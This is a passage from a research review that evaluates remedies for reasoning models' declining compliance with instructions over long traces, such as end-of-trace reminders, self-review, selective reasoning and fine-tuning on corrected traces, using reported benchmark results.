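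Much of that influence therefore came from attention to one early token rather than the text in between. The same technique could test whether an instruction affects later output directly or through the model's restatements of it. If blocking attention to the original constraint late in a trace didn't change compliance, but blocking attention to the restatements did, the model would be relying on the restatements, and fading attention to the prompt would matter much less.

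## What the remedies show about the cause

Researchers have tried several ways to make reasoning models follow instructions better, and each partly tests the explanations for the decay. If distance from the prompt weakens a rule, moving the rule closer should help. If training causes the decay, training on traces that follow instructions should help. If hard problems leave too little capacity for side requirements, a separate check after the model has solved the problem should help. But a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. For example, boosting attention to an instruction improved compliance even in short responses.

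### Repeating the rule at the end of the trace

Fu and colleagues tested the distance view by repeating the constraint closer to the answer. They added the word "Wait" and the constraint to the end of a model's trace, then let the model continue.

Qwen3-32B improved the most, going from satisfying every constraint in 43.81% of MathIF prompts to 59.29%. That is 65 more prompts out of 420, far too many to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rose from 17.14% to 21.66%, a gain of 19 prompts that could be partly luck. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's compliance with single constraints rose by less than one point.

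The added text made the traces longer, so Qwen3-32B's gain is evidence against the idea that length itself is harmful. The gain fits the distance view, because the second copy of the rule was much closer to the answer than the first. The word "Wait" probably doesn't explain the gain, since adding it without the rule lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's compliance in the budget-forcing experiment. But that earlier experiment is only roughly comparable, because it used only GSM8K problems and forced the model to continue at least twice.

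All three models also solved fewer problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's from 31.67% to 22.38%, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's from 51.90% to 30.00%. Fu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reasoning and obedience, a description that fits Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B poorly because that model lost more than two-fifths of its correct answers and gained almost no compliance.

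The interruption may have caused the damage. A model at the end of its trace usually has an answer, and "Wait" followed by a formatting rule might make it doubt that answer or start over. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) similarly reports that a model given a hint partway through its trace would either end its reasoning at once or discard the hint with a word such as "But" or "Actually". To get the model to use the hint, the researchers rewrote it in the model's own style and blocked both reactions for the next 200 tokens. The two weaker models in the MathIF experiment may likewise have ignored the repeated rule. If so, their small gains are poor evidence against the distance view.

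If distance is the cause, repeating the instruction should help more after a 12,000-token trace than after a 1,000-token one. Fu and colleagues report only overall results for each model, so this prediction remains untested.

### Separating nearness from emphasis

Some of the gain from repetition could come from emphasis rather than nearness. Mittal tested a reminder that added emphasis but barely changed the distance. The prompt stated the constraint under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended by telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance was 90% to 100% for every model and added task, compared with 67% to 88% with the original prompts.

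This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of emphasis. The new prompts also dropped the original writing task, leaving only the constraint and the added task. With one arithmetic problem, the average response shrank from 624 tokens to 317, which left fewer chances to violate the constraint. The prompts also no longer contained two tasks that the constraint might apply to.

Mittal's experiment with several constraints per prompt is a fairer test, because it compared matched prompts with and without the closing reminder. The reminder raised compliance by an average of 5.8 percentage points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama-3.3-70B and 1.7 in DeepSeek-V3.1, but in one condition it lowered o4-mini's compliance by 20 points. Each condition had only ten prompts, and compliance was often near 100% without the reminder, which left little room for improvement. Still, these small and inconsistent gains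 make emphasis a less likely explanation for Qwen3-32B's 15-point improvement.

Two controls would make the MathIF experiment more convincing. In one, researchers would insert an irrelevant reminder of the same length at the end of the trace. If compliance rose by as much, the interruption would be responsible, not the rule. In the other, they would insert the second copy of the rule at the start of the trace, which would add the same emphasis but leave the whole trace between the rule and the answer.

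#### A reminder compared with neutral text

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) applied a control much like the first one to a different task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a ledger one record at a time and began each answer with a running count of the records. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record. In some runs, either the last correct count or neutral text of the same length followed the block. Each condition had 20 runs of 200 steps.

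| Text before each record | Runs with a counting error | Answers with a wrong count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block only | 15 of 20 | 37 |
| Block and neutral text | 19 of 20 | 43 |
| Block and correct count every time | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Block and correct count once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21 |

The correct count helped and the neutral text didn't, so the benefit came from the reminder's content or wording. A single reminder was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 got the count right for at least five steps afterward, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

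However, this reminder gave the model the number it needed to increase by one, whereas repeating a rule such as "use no commas" adds no information that isn't already in the prompt.

In another condition, Serval repeated the task's rules before every record, including a rule to flag any record that had appeared before. In all eight runs on the main test machine, the model made a mistake on this rule within the first 25 steps, which it never did without the repeated rules. The added text itself may have caused some of these mistakes, because Serval could not rule out that the irrelevant block doubled mistakes of this kind. Eight runs are few, and Serval treats the result as an observation, not a formal test. But if distance were the main problem, repeating the rules before every step should have helped.

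### Checking the answer afterwards

Another remedy is to have the model review its work. Li, Yu and colleagues had models reason and answer as usual, then check both in a second pass and revise them if necessary. Any of the three explanations could account for an improvement, because the review can bring the rule back into recent text, happens after the model has finished the main task, and gives the model another chance to comply. The cases where review fails are therefore more informative.

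On IFEval, which has mostly simple constraints, review improved 11 of 14 models compared with reasoning alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without reasoning. But Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fell from 40.7% to 34.9%, perhaps because such a small model is poor at criticizing its own work.

On ComplexBench, where constraints depend on one another, review made 10 of the 14 models worse. DeepSeek-V3, which had gained 4 points on IFEval, lost almost 6. So model weakness can't be the whole explanation. Review may also introduce errors into parts of an answer that were already right, and on ComplexBench one broken constraint can cause others to fail.

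Reviewing a draft can help only if the model detects the violation. Yakovleva and colleagues used three constraint types from IFEval to train Qwen3-32B to draft an answer in its trace, check the draft against each requirement, and revise it if necessary. The trained model followed the procedure in 92% of responses, but it flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a rule. Since 62% of those revisions succeeded, the review repaired about 11% of the faulty drafts.

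Distance between the rule and the text probably did not cause the missed violations, because the procedure told the model to name each requirement and cite evidence from the draft it had just written. The model seems to have had trouble detecting violations even when the two were close together.

The procedure did help with the constraint types used in training. For prompts with one such constraint, compliance rose from 85% to 89% after training, and to 96% when the prompt also asked for the review. Drafting and checking add text to the trace, so this is another case where more reasoning improved compliance. For single constraints of other types, compliance fell from 93% to 91%, a drop that could be chance.

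### A second attempt after feedback

In another ReasonIF experiment, Kwon and colleagues told models when their traces had broken the rule and asked them to answer again. Average compliance in the trace rose by 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, at 23.7 points, but no model's compliance reached 45%.

Much of this gain could occur even if the feedback had no effect. A trace that passed the first time kept its mark, and only the failures got a second attempt, so the score could not fall. If every trace had the same 15.6% chance of complying and the two attempts were independent, the gain would be

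gain from a second attempt = (1 − 0.156) × 0.156 = 13.2 percentage points

The actual gain from extra attempts alone was probably smaller, because some rules were much harder for the models than others. No model followed the uppercase or JSON rule in its trace on the first attempt, so trying again would probably not have helped with those. Part of the remaining gain came from the word-limit rule, which the shorter second traces met more easily.

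The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the distance view. The feedback message published in *ReasonIF* includes the original question and the failed trace but does not restate the rule, so the rule was farther back during the second attempt than during the first. Yet the gain of 16.6 points means that about 20% of second attempts complied, compared with 15.6% of first attempts. If distance were the main cause, compliance should have dropped, especially since the models had already failed on these prompts. The shorter traces and the emphasis in the feedback may have offset some effect of distance.

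### Reasoning only when it helps

One possible remedy is to have models answer directly on prompts where reasoning may harm compliance. Li, Yu and colleagues let each model decide from the instruction whether to reason. Compared with always reasoning, this improved 10 of 14 models on IFEval and all 14 on ComplexBench. The models reasoned on most of the prompts where it would help, but also on many where it wouldn't.

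The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a separate classifier to decide when a model should reason, based on whether reasoning was likely to help. To label the prompts, they ran each one with and without reasoning and recorded which answer satisfied more constraints. They used half the prompts for training and the other half for testing. Each model needed its own classifier because reasoning helps different models on different prompts.

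The classifier improved nearly all the models on both benchmarks. The table compares it with always reasoning and never reasoning on IFEval.

| Model | Always reasoning (%) | Classifier decides (%) | Never reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.0 | 69.7 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.3 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5 | 85.8 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.7 | 68.8 | 63.6 |

Of the 13 models with published IFEval scores, 10 scored higher without any reasoning than with the classifier. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the classifier was tested on only half the prompts. Even so, much of the classifier's benefit evidently comes from switching reasoning off.

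Skipping the trace reveals little about the cause because it removes three possible causes at once: the distance between the prompt and the answer, any habits the model has learned for reasoning, and any errors or distractions that the reasoning introduces. To test distance, researchers could keep the reasoning but shorten it, and see whether compliance recovers gradually.

### Training on traces that follow the rule

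A more direct prediction of the training view is that models should follow instructions in their traces if developers train them to. Kwon and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on its own traces, rewritten to follow ReasonIF's six types of instruction. Scripts capitalized the text, removed commas, and added JSON formatting or disclaimers. GPT-4o rewrote the traces that had to use a particular language or stay under a word limit.

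After training on 238 examples, the model followed the rule in 27% of its traces, up from 11%. Compliance rose from zero to 35% for the uppercase rule, 14% for the closing disclaimer and 9% for JSON, but fell for word limits. Accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. A longer run with another 715 examples raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, because the training questions came from a different source than the test questions.

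Like the results of Yakovleva and colleagues, these gains favor the training view, because the rule stayed in the same place in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1's perfect score on language rules also favors this view, because its training rewarded language consistency.

But the gains don't rule out distance as a contributing cause, since fine-tuning might also strengthen attention to a distant rule or shorten the traces. Fine-tuning might instead teach the model only to begin correctly, and the recent text then helps it keep following the rule. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that many failures occur at the first token of the trace, and that traces starting in the required style often continue in it. For style rules like these, distance can't cause the initial failure, and it may matter little afterward.

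#### The closing disclaimer as a harder test

A closing disclaimer is a better test of whether training can overcome distance, because the model must write it when the rule is farthest away. To compare training methods, Yakovleva and colleagues corrected a set of Qwen3-32B's traces, then trained one version of the model to imitate the whole corrected traces and another to learn only the corrections. The table also includes a version that imitated complete traces from GPT-5 and one that received fresh corrections during training. The last column shows accuracy on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems with no reasoning instruction.

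| Training | All six rules (%) | Closing disclaimer (%) | Olympiad problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13 | 7 | 61 |
| Whole corrected traces | 40 | 9 | 61 |
| Corrections only, same traces | 87 | 79 | 57 |
| Fresh corrections during training | 97 | 94 | 59 |
| Complete GPT-5 traces | 92 | 83 | 43 |

Training the model to imitate whole traces barely improved compliance with the disclaimer rule, while training it on only the corrections raised compliance to 79%. Both methods used the same traces, with the rule in the same position in the prompt. A likely reason for the difference is that a disclaimer takes up only a few words of a long trace, so it has little influence on training when the model learns to imitate every word. Those few words make up most or all of what the model learns from that trace when it trains on only the corrections.

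Unlike imitating whole traces, training on corrections also included a penalty for departing from the original model elsewhere in the trace. Overall compliance was still 85% without this penalty, so the penalty can't explain most of the advantage over imitation.

A model can therefore learn to follow a rule at the end of its trace without a nearby reminder. This suggests that distance from the instruction probably doesn't set a firm limit on compliance, at least for traces of the lengths in ReasonIF. Distance could still make the rule harder to learn and could matter more in longer traces.

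The results also suggest that compliance can improve with little loss of mathematical ability. Training with fresh corrections lowered accuracy on the olympiad problems by 2 points, compared with 18 points for imitating GPT-5's traces. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that copying another model's reasoning disrupted habits Qwen3-32B used to solve problems.

#### Examples, rewards and reminders

Showing a model worked examples in the prompt is easier than training it. Li, Yu and colleagues tried this with four examples of reasoning and answers that satisfied every constraint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 79.5% to 87.4% on IFEval, but Llama-3.1-70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5%, and 7 of the 13 models with published scores got worse. The prompt had room for only a few long examples, and these came from certain models' outputs, which may have made them less suitable for other models.

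Rewarding compliance is another option, but a model can't learn from a reward it never earns. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) and *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) therefore break prompts with many constraints into a series of easier ones, adding constraints gradually. Without this step, the model in *Instructions are all you need* earned fewer rewards and was worse at learning to follow constraints. This supports the earlier explanation for why a compliance reward never taught Qwen3-32B to reason in JSON.

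*OPRD* (2026) describes giving coding agents reminders right after a tool's output reveals a failure or shows that the agent is drifting from its task. These reminders could help because they are close to the agent's next action, but they may also help by pointing to a specific problem. To tell which mattered, the researchers would also need to test equally late reminders about something else.

Neither Kwon and colleagues nor Yakovleva and colleagues break down their gains by trace length, although doing so would help separate the explanations. If training raised compliance from 20% to 60% in short traces and from 5% to 60% in long ones, that would suggest that the original model had particular trouble with long traces and that training corrected it. If compliance instead rose from 10% to 60% at every length, the original problem would have had little to do with distance.
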